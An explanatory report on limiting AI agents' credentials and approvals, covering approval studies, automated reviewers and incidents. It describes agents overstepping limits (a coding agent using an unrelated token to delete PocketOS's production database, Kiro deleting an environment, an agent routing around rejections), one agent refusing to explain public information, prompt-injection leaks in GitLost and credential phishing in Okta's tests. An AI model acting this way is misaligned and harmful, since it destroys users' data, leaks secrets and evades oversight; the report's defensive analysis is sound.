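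The design works only if the description includes every detail that affects what the request can do and the phone displays it accurately. The description may contain a hash of an email's text instead of the text itself. The hash prevents the agent from changing the text, but Maria can't read the email from its hash, so her phone must also show the text.

Yu and colleagues prove that SUDP is secure under these conditions and standard cryptographic assumptions. They haven't yet checked the proofs by computer. In their tests, the protocol added 0.76 milliseconds to each request, but they simulated the passkey in software and didn't measure how long people take to decide. They acknowledge that if Maria approves a dangerous request, the custodian will carry it out.

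### How often people notice a dangerous request

Anthropic tested people's attention in a coding study with 1,053 paid professional testers. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Approving it did no harm.

The testers rejected the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic's classifier, an AI model that reviews each action, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Of the 116 commands that the classifier let through, the testers rejected only 6. They rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

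Anthropic makes the classifier, so it has an interest in this result. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Coding commands also differ from account actions, because a person may not understand a long command but can easily see that an email is going to a stranger.

People did better in Yan's experiment with account actions. Those who were asked to approve each action blocked 60% of the overreach, although participants who had chosen "ask" in their own rules then approved most of it. But each person made at most 18 decisions, and overreach was common, so someone who sees one bad request among hundreds would probably do worse.

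Anthropic also reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. The difference suggests that users think more about plans than about single commands, though they may reject a plan because they prefer another design rather than because they've noticed a danger. The 97% figure is weak evidence of carelessness, because a careful user would also approve 97% of prompts if 97% were harmless.

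Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with automated review. This wasn't a controlled experiment, because users chose the mode themselves and may have used each one for different work. Another limitation is that a model graded the harm.

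### What the approver sees

Even an attentive person can't judge a request if the approval prompt leaves out important facts. Hossain and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an auditor only the summary totals. A supplier's note contains a prompt injection that makes the agent copy the raw invoice data into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to email this file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks normal, so an ordinary approval prompt doesn't reveal that the email would break the user's rule.

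Hossain and colleagues compared four ways of presenting such requests. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each interface. Each person made 12 decisions about email, calendars, documents or purchasing. Half of the requests were malicious.

| What the approver saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
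| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

In the invoice example, the last interface displayed a statement that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and would send it to the auditor. The statement linked to the steps that supported it, but the interface didn't show the approver whether the request broke the rule.

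Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Organising the same facts around the consequence may have reduced unsafe approvals further. After statistical adjustment, the estimated reduction compared with the log was 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% credible interval ranged from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. When a violation depended on a connection across several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each interface.

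People also took about twice as long with the more informative interfaces as with the short description. At 33 seconds each, 100 requests a day would take 55 minutes, and few people would put up with that for long.

Real users would also encounter far fewer malicious requests than the participants did. Suppose someone used the best interface for 1,000 requests, one of which was malicious. At the error rates in the experiment, they would wrongly refuse about 142 legitimate requests and have a 24% chance of approving the malicious one. In practice, people would probably start approving almost everything out of habit. Hossain and colleagues expect this to become the main risk when violations are rare.

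The researchers didn't preregister their analysis. The descriptions of consequences they showed were also always correct. In real use, a confidently worded but incorrect summary could mislead the approver, so they recommend testing whether people notice such mistakes.

### How software practitioners decide

For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permission requests, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skim them, and 20.6% approve by default. One-third said they had become less careful over time, which the researchers think is probably an underestimate. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

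About 77% of practitioners said they check more carefully when an agent wants to write or delete something or gain more privileges, and 64% when a request is unexpected. Removing routine prompts may therefore help unusual ones stand out. However, 59% said they would never give an agent access to email or other personal information, so people who let agents manage their mail may check requests differently.

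Salerno and colleagues recommend showing whether an action can be undone, and how. A request to trash a message could show that Gmail keeps it for 30 days, and a request to send one could show that Maria can't take it back after the recipient has read it. Irreversible actions could require a second confirmation.

A rejection can also be ambiguous. One interviewee refused several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which then stopped asking and continued in another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether Codex was still staying within the limits. It is often useful for an agent to look for a safer method after a rejection, but the user may have meant to rule out the whole approach. If Maria refuses to let an agent email a contract to a stranger, the agent shouldn't try to share it through a web link instead. Salerno and colleagues suggest letting users choose whether to reject a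 single action or the whole approach.

### Fewer and larger decisions

One way to preserve people's attention is to let agents act without asking where they can't do much harm. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports, citing Anthropic, that automatically approving actions inside a sandbox (an isolated environment) reduces Claude Code's approval prompts by 84%. This works less well for account actions, because a sandbox can't contain an email after the agent has sent it.

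Users can also approve a plan instead of each step. In SUDP's strict version, the user signs a list of operations and the custodian checks every operation against it. But an agent often doesn't know all the steps in advance, as with the to-do list in Progent's example. If the user checks the work only at the end, an early mistake can spoil everything that follows. Salerno and colleagues cite a study in which 48 participants preferred to confirm an agent's work at intermediate points instead of only at the end.

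Alternatively, the user can review the agent's changes before they take effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) presents YoloFS, a filesystem that keeps an agent's changes separate until the user accepts them. The paper notes that a command may not reveal its effects. For example, a user might approve a command that builds a program without knowing that one of the program's components will steal an SSH key.

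In tests on 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time with or without YoloFS, but needed less input from the user with it. Another 11 tasks had hidden harmful side effects, and agents noticed and undid the damage in 8 of them. In the other 3, YoloFS held the changes for the user to review, but the user would still have had to notice the problem.

Similarly, Maria's agent could draft email replies throughout the day for her to review together in the afternoon. This would interrupt her only once, and she would see each reply's recipient and text. She would need to send the drafts herself or approve a fixed list, so that the agent couldn't change them after her review.

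### Limits on approval requests

A hijacked agent can keep asking until the user gives in or makes a mistake. Suppose Maria has a 24% chance of approving a malicious request, the rate for the best interface in Hossain's experiment. If her decisions were independent, five attempts would give the attacker a 1 − 0.76⁵ chance of success, or about 75%. Real decisions aren't independent, because repeated requests may make her suspicious or wear her down.

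Hartman recommends capping the number of approval requests from each agent. The draft also includes alerts when an agent's pattern of requests changes, a mandatory pause after several approvals in a row, and occasional tests of the approver's attention using harmless requests that look suspicious.

Hartman presents no evidence on how well these measures work, and acknowledges that technical controls can't fully solve the human problem. A cap on requests seems the most useful measure, because it also limits how many requests an attacker can make. But a hijacked agent could use up the allowance and delay legitimate requests, so reaching the cap should also alert the user. The attention tests could backfire if people learn to assume suspicious requests are only tests.

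### Automated reviewers

A model can review many more requests than a person can. In Claude Code's auto mode, some harmless actions, such as reading files, run without review, and a model checks riskier actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the reviewing model is given the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the material the agent has read. The agent therefore can't influence the review by justifying its actions, and a prompt injection on a web page doesn't reach the reviewing model directly.

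The review has two stages. A quick check blocks anything that looks dangerous, and the model then reconsiders the blocked actions more carefully. In a test on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, the second stage reduced the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%. But on a set of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far, it also raised the share let through from 6.6% to 17%.

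In most of the cases Anthropic examined where the reviewing model let a dangerous action through, it had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, a request to "clean up" proposed code doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the code's history. If the reviewing model blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code prompts the user to take over, or stops if no user is available.

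OpenAI introduced a similar reviewer for Codex in April 2026. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate agent that decides, in place of the user, whether Codex may take an action outside its sandbox. The agent also reviews some requests to connected apps, so it can cover account actions. OpenAI calls it "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because it doesn't expand what the sandbox allows.

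According to OpenAI, Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often in this mode, and the reviewer approves around 99% of the actions it checks. That is higher than the 97% approval rate of Claude Code's users, so a high approval rate alone isn't enough to tell whether a reviewer is careless.

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test both products against 72 prompt-injection scenarios, with ten attempts at each. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.83% succeeded with Auto-review and 19.03% with full access and no review. Attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even without auto mode, so the test is little help in judging how much protection Claude's reviewer adds. The results do suggest that OpenAI's reviewer blocked many attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. OpenAI has since released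 a new version.

Anthropic announced in October that auto mode would also become the default in most Claude apps on several plans. Its published evidence covers only Claude Code, so it is unclear how well the reviewer works on emails, calendar changes or payments.

Software can also check some rules without using a model. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records which data went into each file and compares the agent's next action with the user's rules. It detected 107 of 120 violations and raised 5 false alarms on 120 legitimate actions. They then let it block actions by two agents running small open models. Attacks that caused an unauthorised effect fell from 52 to 6 out of 120 for one agent, and from 58 to 7 for the other. Each agent also completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate tasks.

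The monitor depends on complete records of what the agent has done. In a test with some records missing, it blocked so many uncertain actions that the agent completed only 76.7% of its legitimate tasks. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending uncertain cases to a person and explaining which evidence is missing.

### Refusing without asking

Some requests shouldn't produce an approval prompt. OneCLI's block rules reject them immediately, so nobody can approve them by accident. Anthropic's reviewer never approves sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to do this must leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

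Blocking suits actions that are very harmful and rarely necessary. If Maria wants to delete a message permanently or create a mail filter, she can do it herself in Gmail. The small inconvenience is worthwhile because she has to start the action deliberately and can't approve it while clicking through similar prompts. Blocking works less well for an action the agent often needs, since she would soon remove the rule.

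### When to ask a person

The best argument for human approval is that the user knows what they want. Anthropic's reviewer mostly fails when it has to decide whether the user agreed to something, which the user can often say immediately. A person may also notice an attack that fools both the agent and a model reviewing it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

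The evidence is much less favourable to relying on people for every request. They miss many dangerous actions, become less careful with repetition, and can't judge facts that the prompt doesn't show. Automated reviewers don't get tired, but they make mistakes too, and their makers produced much of the evidence for them. People and automated reviewers therefore suit different requests. For Maria's mail agent, the division might look like this:

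| Request | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Archive a newsletter | Automatic, up to 50 a day | Easy to undo |
| Answer a known customer | Maria reviews the drafts once a day | She can judge the recipient and text |
| Write to a new address | Maria confirms with her passkey | Rare, and potentially serious |
| Delete permanently or create a filter | Refused without asking | The agent never needs it |

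An automated reviewer could check the drafts before Maria sees them and point out anything unusual, such as one customer's details in a reply to another. It shouldn't be able to approve anything her policy forbids.

Approval makes a harmful action less likely, but it doesn't reduce the worst-case damage, because Maria might approve every request. She should therefore set a rate limit even on actions that need her approval. If her agent can write to at most three new addresses a day, it can't email hundreds of strangers on an afternoon when she approves requests carelessly.

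## Recorded incidents and which limits would have mattered

Most of the evidence on these limits comes from simulated tasks and paid testers. Four cases from 2025 and 2026, and a set of tests by the identity company Okta, show more directly how agents' credentials lead to harm. For each one, we can judge whether a limit would have prevented the harm, reduced it or changed nothing, but nobody can confirm these judgements by rerunning the events with the limit in place.

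### The PocketOS database

PocketOS is a small company whose software helps car-rental businesses manage reservations, payments and customer records. Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database, the one its customers were using. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* entry dates the deletion to 24 April 2026. The fullest account is founder Jer Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

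The agent was working in a staging environment, a separate setup for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems. To do so, it looked for an API token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but the token also allowed the agent to delete production volumes, which took only a single request. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds and also erased the backups, because Railway kept them in the same volume.

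The most recent backup Crane could restore was three months old. The next morning, the rental businesses had no record of the people arriving to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the database, according to *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* by Railway employee Abdelwahab, so the lasting loss was much smaller than Crane feared when he wrote his post.

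Crane and Railway disagree about whether a narrower token was available. Crane says that Railway's tokens have no scopes and that each one is "effectively root", so it allows everything. Abdelwahab says that customers could limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, but that this one had access to the whole account, and that Railway's token page didn't make the difference obvious. Both are partly right, because even Railway's narrowest token allows any action within one environment, as The Daily WTF, a website about software blunders, points out. A token limited to the staging environment couldn't have touched the production database, but one that could change production domains could also have deleted production volumes, so Railway didn't offer the domains-only token that Crane thought he had.

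A credential gateway could have supplied that missing limit by forwarding domain changes and refusing all other requests, but only if the real token was stored in the gateway and not in a file the agent could read. Giving the agent its own identity would have changed nothing by itself, because the agent used a token that PocketOS had issued for another purpose.

Any rate limit above zero would also have allowed the deletion. Expiry might well have prevented it. Abdelwahab describes the token as long-lived, and if it had expired when the domain work was finished, the agent could not have used it. Neither account gives the token's age, so the domain work may still have been going on.

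Requiring approval would probably have stopped the deletion, but that depends on what the approval prompt showed. The request identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits. When Crane asked the agent to explain, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. That reply is weak evidence of what the model was doing at the time, but a hurried person looking at the same string could easily have made the same guess. A useful prompt would have shown that the volume held production data.

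Railway's dashboard already delayed volume deletions by 48 hours so that customers could undo them, while its API deleted volumes immediately. Abdelwahab says that Railway has since added the delay to the API. In June, however, a customer, whoszsubham (2026), asked Railway in *Accidentally deleted production project + Postgres* to restore a project they had deleted by mistake through its command-line tool. Railway's support team replied that deletions through that tool or the API were still immediate and permanent. The change may cover only single volumes, since this case involved a whole project, or the reply may have been wrong. Customers who rely on the delay should test it on something they don't need.

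### The Cost Explorer outage

In December 2025, a 13-hour outage affected AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on Amazon's cloud. *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, in the Financial Times, cites four people familiar with the matter. They said engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, to make certain changes, and that it decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

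Amazon disputes this account. It attributes the outage to "user error", specifically "misconfigured access controls", and not to AI, and it called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence. It says the outage was brief, affected one service in one of 39 regions and led to no customer inquiries. The Decoder reports that the region was in mainland China, and that Amazon told the Financial Times the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

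The two accounts are more compatible than they sound, since both involve an AI tool and a role with too many permissions. Amazon's statement gives no duration and doesn't address whether Kiro chose to delete the environment. Neither account establishes how quickly the deletion happened, since the 13 hours is the length of the interruption. The Financial Times also reported a second outage, but Amazon says the claim that it affected AWS is "entirely false".

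The choice of limits hardly depends on whether the user or the AI was to blame, though that matters for Amazon's reputation. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have caused the same outage. That is an argument for a narrower role, which would have stopped the deletion whether a person or the agent requested it. Amazon's explanation is some of the best evidence for least privilege in these cases, because the company was trying to defend its agent.

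Only the engineer's permissions seem to have limited what Kiro could do. A separate identity would have helped only if Amazon had also given it fewer permissions. Expiring access would have made no difference, because the agent was working on a current task. A rate limit probably wouldn't have helped either, though that depends on how many requests it takes to delete the environment.

It is harder to judge whether requiring approval would have mattered. PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool* quotes an Amazon spokesperson who said that Kiro requests authorisation by default before taking any action. So someone either approved the deletion or had configured Kiro not to prompt for approval, and the public accounts don't show which. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems. A colleague could notice an overly broad role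 before an agent uses it, which may be easier than spotting one bad command among many.

### The tokens stolen from Drift

Drift, owned by the sales software company Salesloft, is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to visitors. Many of these companies had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they keep customer records, so Drift held an OAuth token for each of them. According to The Record's *Salesloft*, an intruder had access to Salesloft's GitHub account from March to June 2025, then entered Drift's cloud environment and stole the tokens. Google counted at least 700 victims. As in the LiteLLM compromise, one vendor's weakness exposed credentials for many organisations. The theft didn't depend on the chat agent's behaviour, so a better model wouldn't have helped.

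*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) dates the thefts to between 8 and 18 August. The thief exported large amounts of data from Salesforce and searched it for passwords and keys to other systems. They also used tokens from Drift's email integration to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts.

One of the victims, the internet company Cloudflare (2025), reconstructed the theft from its logs. All times are in UTC.

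| Date in August 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12th, 22:14 | The thief logs in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account and lists the types of record |
| 13th–14th | The thief studies how Cloudflare handles support cases and looks up the API's limits |
| 16th, 19:28 | The thief counts the support cases |
| 17th, 11:11–11:15 | The thief copies the text of the cases in one bulk job, then deletes the job |
| 20th | Salesloft revokes Drift's connections to Salesforce |
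| 23rd | Salesforce and Salesloft notify Cloudflare |

The thief had access for more than four days before stealing the cases, but the bulk job took less than three and a half minutes. Cloudflare searched the stolen text and found 104 of its own API tokens. It replaced them all and saw no sign that anyone had misused them.

A limit on the number of requests would hardly have slowed the thief, who needed only one bulk job. Cloudflare believes the thief looked up the limits in order to stay within them and avoid detection. A cap on the number of records would have worked better. If Salesforce had let Drift's account read 500 cases a day, the thief could have used nine daily allowances between the first login and the revocation, or 4,500 cases. That might be a small part of a large company's records, but some of those cases could still contain a key. A website's chat agent presumably never needs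 to export every support case, so forbidding bulk exports would be simpler.

Expiry would have helped less than the long delay suggests. Larsen and colleagues report that Salesloft and Salesforce revoked refresh tokens as well as access tokens, so the thief may have been able to keep renewing access. Even without renewal, a one-hour token would have lasted long enough for the export. A shorter expiry time would mainly have made it harder for the thief to spend days studying the system before exporting the data.

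Drift already had its own identity, which didn't prevent the theft but let Cloudflare disable Drift's account without locking out its own employees. Approval could have stopped the bulk export only if Salesforce itself had held the request. A gateway in front of the chat agent wouldn't have helped, because the thief used the stolen token directly.

There is direct evidence for one limit, because it was in place during an attack. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) reports that someone also tried to use a stolen Drift token on Okta's Salesforce account, but failed because Okta had configured Salesforce to accept connections only from approved internet addresses. Okta was targeted in the same campaign as the other companies, with the same kind of token, so its different outcome is strong evidence for this restriction. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) reports that Okta escaped again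 when thieves stole tokens from another software supplier, Gainsight, in autumn 2025. Okta has an interest in promoting its security, but other companies can use the same Salesforce setting without buying anything from Okta.

Okta says many online services don't offer address restrictions. These restrictions could also fail against an intruder who sends requests from the supplier's own servers, since the customer has approved those addresses. The Drift thief had been inside Drift's cloud environment and might have been able to do this. Tying tokens to a cryptographic key, as DPoP does, has a similar weakness if the intruder can also use the key.

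### The GitHub Agentic Workflows demonstration

GitHub Agentic Workflows lets the owner of a code repository run an AI agent in response to events there, such as a new issue (a bug report or request). On 7 July 2026, the security company Noma Security disclosed an attack on it called GitLost, according to SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026). Noma's researchers put a prompt injection in an issue in an organisation's public repository. The agent then copied material from a private repository into a public comment.

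The agent stayed within its permissions. InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) reports that the workflow could read the issue, post a comment in reply, and read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones. According to GitHub's *Frequently Asked Questions*, workflows can't read other repositories by default; someone has to supply a personal access token that allows it. This was a demonstration, so there is no record of how quickly a victim responded, but a quick response would hardly help because anyone can copy the comment once it is public.

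Four months earlier, GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) had warned of this kind of leak, in which a hijacked agent could hide secrets in public issues and comments. The first protection it describes is an isolated container with a firewall and a gateway for the agent's tools. A firewall can stop an agent from contacting an attacker's server, but this agent only had to post on GitHub, which was its job.

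*GitInject* (2026), a paper on attacks against agents that work on code repositories, attributes such leaks to what Simon Willison named the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with outsiders. Removing any one of these would have prevented this leak. For example, without the extra token, the same issue could have led the agent to post a strange comment, but not to leak a private file.

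The Next Web's *'GitLost'* reports that, according to the researchers, the flaw can't be fixed in code. That may be true of the model's tendency to follow planted instructions, but an owner can still remove the token. South's recommendation to match an agent's permissions to those of the people who will see its output also applies here. Everyone can see public comments, so an agent that writes them should read only public material.

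A separate identity with the same permissions would not have helped. A rate limit would not have helped either, because one comment was enough, nor would an expiry date, because the agent needs access while it answers an issue. If a person had been required to approve each comment, they might have noticed the private material, but only if the approval prompt showed where the text came from.

### Okta's tests of OpenClaw agents

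In the GitHub case, the agent disclosed data it could read. An agent can also disclose credentials it holds. *Phishing the agent* (Kirk and Daly, 2026) describes how Okta's researchers ran OpenClaw with several models to test when it would reveal passwords, keys and tokens.

| Situation | Model | What the agent disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Filling in a form on a mock shop's website, with no attacker | dolphin-mistral:7b, a small model without the usual safety training | All its stored credentials |
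| Acting as an IT helpdesk administrator | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | A Wi-Fi password |
| Taking orders from an attacker who had taken over the user's Telegram account | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | An OAuth token |
| Answering a request for a test Gmail account's refresh token | Not stated | The token, followed by a warning to revoke it |

The agents also refused some requests. Models in the Claude family often recognised malicious requests and stayed cautious for the rest of the conversation. One agent became so cautious that it wouldn't explain how a session token was stored, even though that information was public.

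These tests show what can happen but not how often, because Kirk and Daly give no success rates. Kirk said of the work in IT Brew's *How Okta exposed open source AI agents' security flaws*, "We just started playing around with OpenClaw." The most dramatic result came from a small model that few people would choose for their main account, and newer models may do better than the Claude versions Okta used. Okta also sells products that manage agents' access. However, another security company, Varonis, got similar results in its own lab, where an OpenClaw agent revealed mock AWS keys and customer data in phishing tests (Yashar, 2026, *Phishing for Lobsters*).

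The Telegram test illustrates Hartman's warning that an attacker could take over the approver's messaging channel. If the agent's approval requests had gone to the same chat, the attacker could have approved them.

Apple's Keychain, which stores passwords on a Mac, can require the user's approval before releasing one. In the helpdesk test, the user had earlier chosen "always allow" for certain items, so the agent could retrieve the Wi-Fi password without new approval.

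Kirk and Daly conclude that "Agents can't expose secrets they were never given". This supports using a credential gateway, though a gateway can't protect a password that the user types into the conversation. In another test, the agent asked for the user's X login details in a Telegram chat, where anyone with access could have read them.

The other limits matter mostly after a leak. Separate credentials would be easier to revoke, and an expiry date would limit how long a leaked access token works, though it wouldn't help with the Wi-Fi password. A rate limit would barely help, because the agent can disclose everything in one message.

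### Each limit against each case

The table collects these counterfactual judgements. Each assumes that someone had set up the limit correctly and that nothing else about the case was different.

| Case (counterfactual) | Own identity | Narrow policy | Rate limit | Expiry | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | No change | Prevented, if it covered the token in the file | No change | Prevented, if the token had ended with the domain work | Probably prevented, if the prompt mentioned production |
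| Cost Explorer | No change without fewer permissions | Prevented | Probably no change | No change | Unclear, because someone may have approved the deletion |
| Drift | Already in place; made revocation easier | Prevented the bulk export | Reduced, if it counted records | Reduced at most | Prevented the bulk export, if Salesforce enforced it |
| GitHub Agentic Workflows | No change | Prevented | No change | No change | Possibly prevented, if the prompt showed the text's source |
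| Okta's tests | Reduced later misuse | Prevented, if the agent couldn't read the credentials | No change | Reduced for short-lived tokens | Possibly prevented, but not through a hijacked chat |

A narrow policy does best in every row, but this is partly because the rules are easy to choose once we know what the agent did. Crane didn't know that the token could delete anything, and Amazon was surprised by its engineer's permissions, so both would have had to discover the problem before they could write the right rule. An expiry date or a default that blocks unlisted operations requires less foresight, because it also covers permissions that nobody remembered.

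The cases can't show how often each limit works in practice, since most became public because something went wrong. Companies rarely report that a limit worked, for example that a narrow token stopped an agent from deleting a database. Okta's account of the failed Drift attempt is an exception.

### Fast destruction, slow theft and permitted disclosure

Limits meant to prevent fast destruction have to be in place before the first harmful request. At PocketOS, nobody could have noticed the problem and revoked the token within nine seconds. A narrow policy or a required approval can stop the request, and if both fail, a delay before permanent deletion lets the owner recover the data. Rate limits help only when the destruction takes many requests, as deleting Summer Yue's mail did.

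When a theft takes days, other limits have time to work. Drift's tokens stayed valid for eight days after the thief first logged in to Cloudflare's account, so a daily cap on records could have reduced the loss considerably. Expiry can also help if the thief can't renew the token. Judging by Okta's experience, the most effective limit is one that makes a stolen token useless outside its normal setting. It works even when the token's scopes are too broad and nobody has noticed the theft.

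Rate limits and expiring access do little to stop an agent from disclosing private data through actions it is allowed to take, because one comment or message can be enough. Keeping private data and public output apart, as Maria does with her mail and research agents, is more reliable. An organisation on GitHub could run one agent that reads private repositories and reports only to employees, and another that answers public issues without access to anything private. The second agent would give less informed answers because it couldn't look up a related bug in private code, and an employee would sometimes have to step in.
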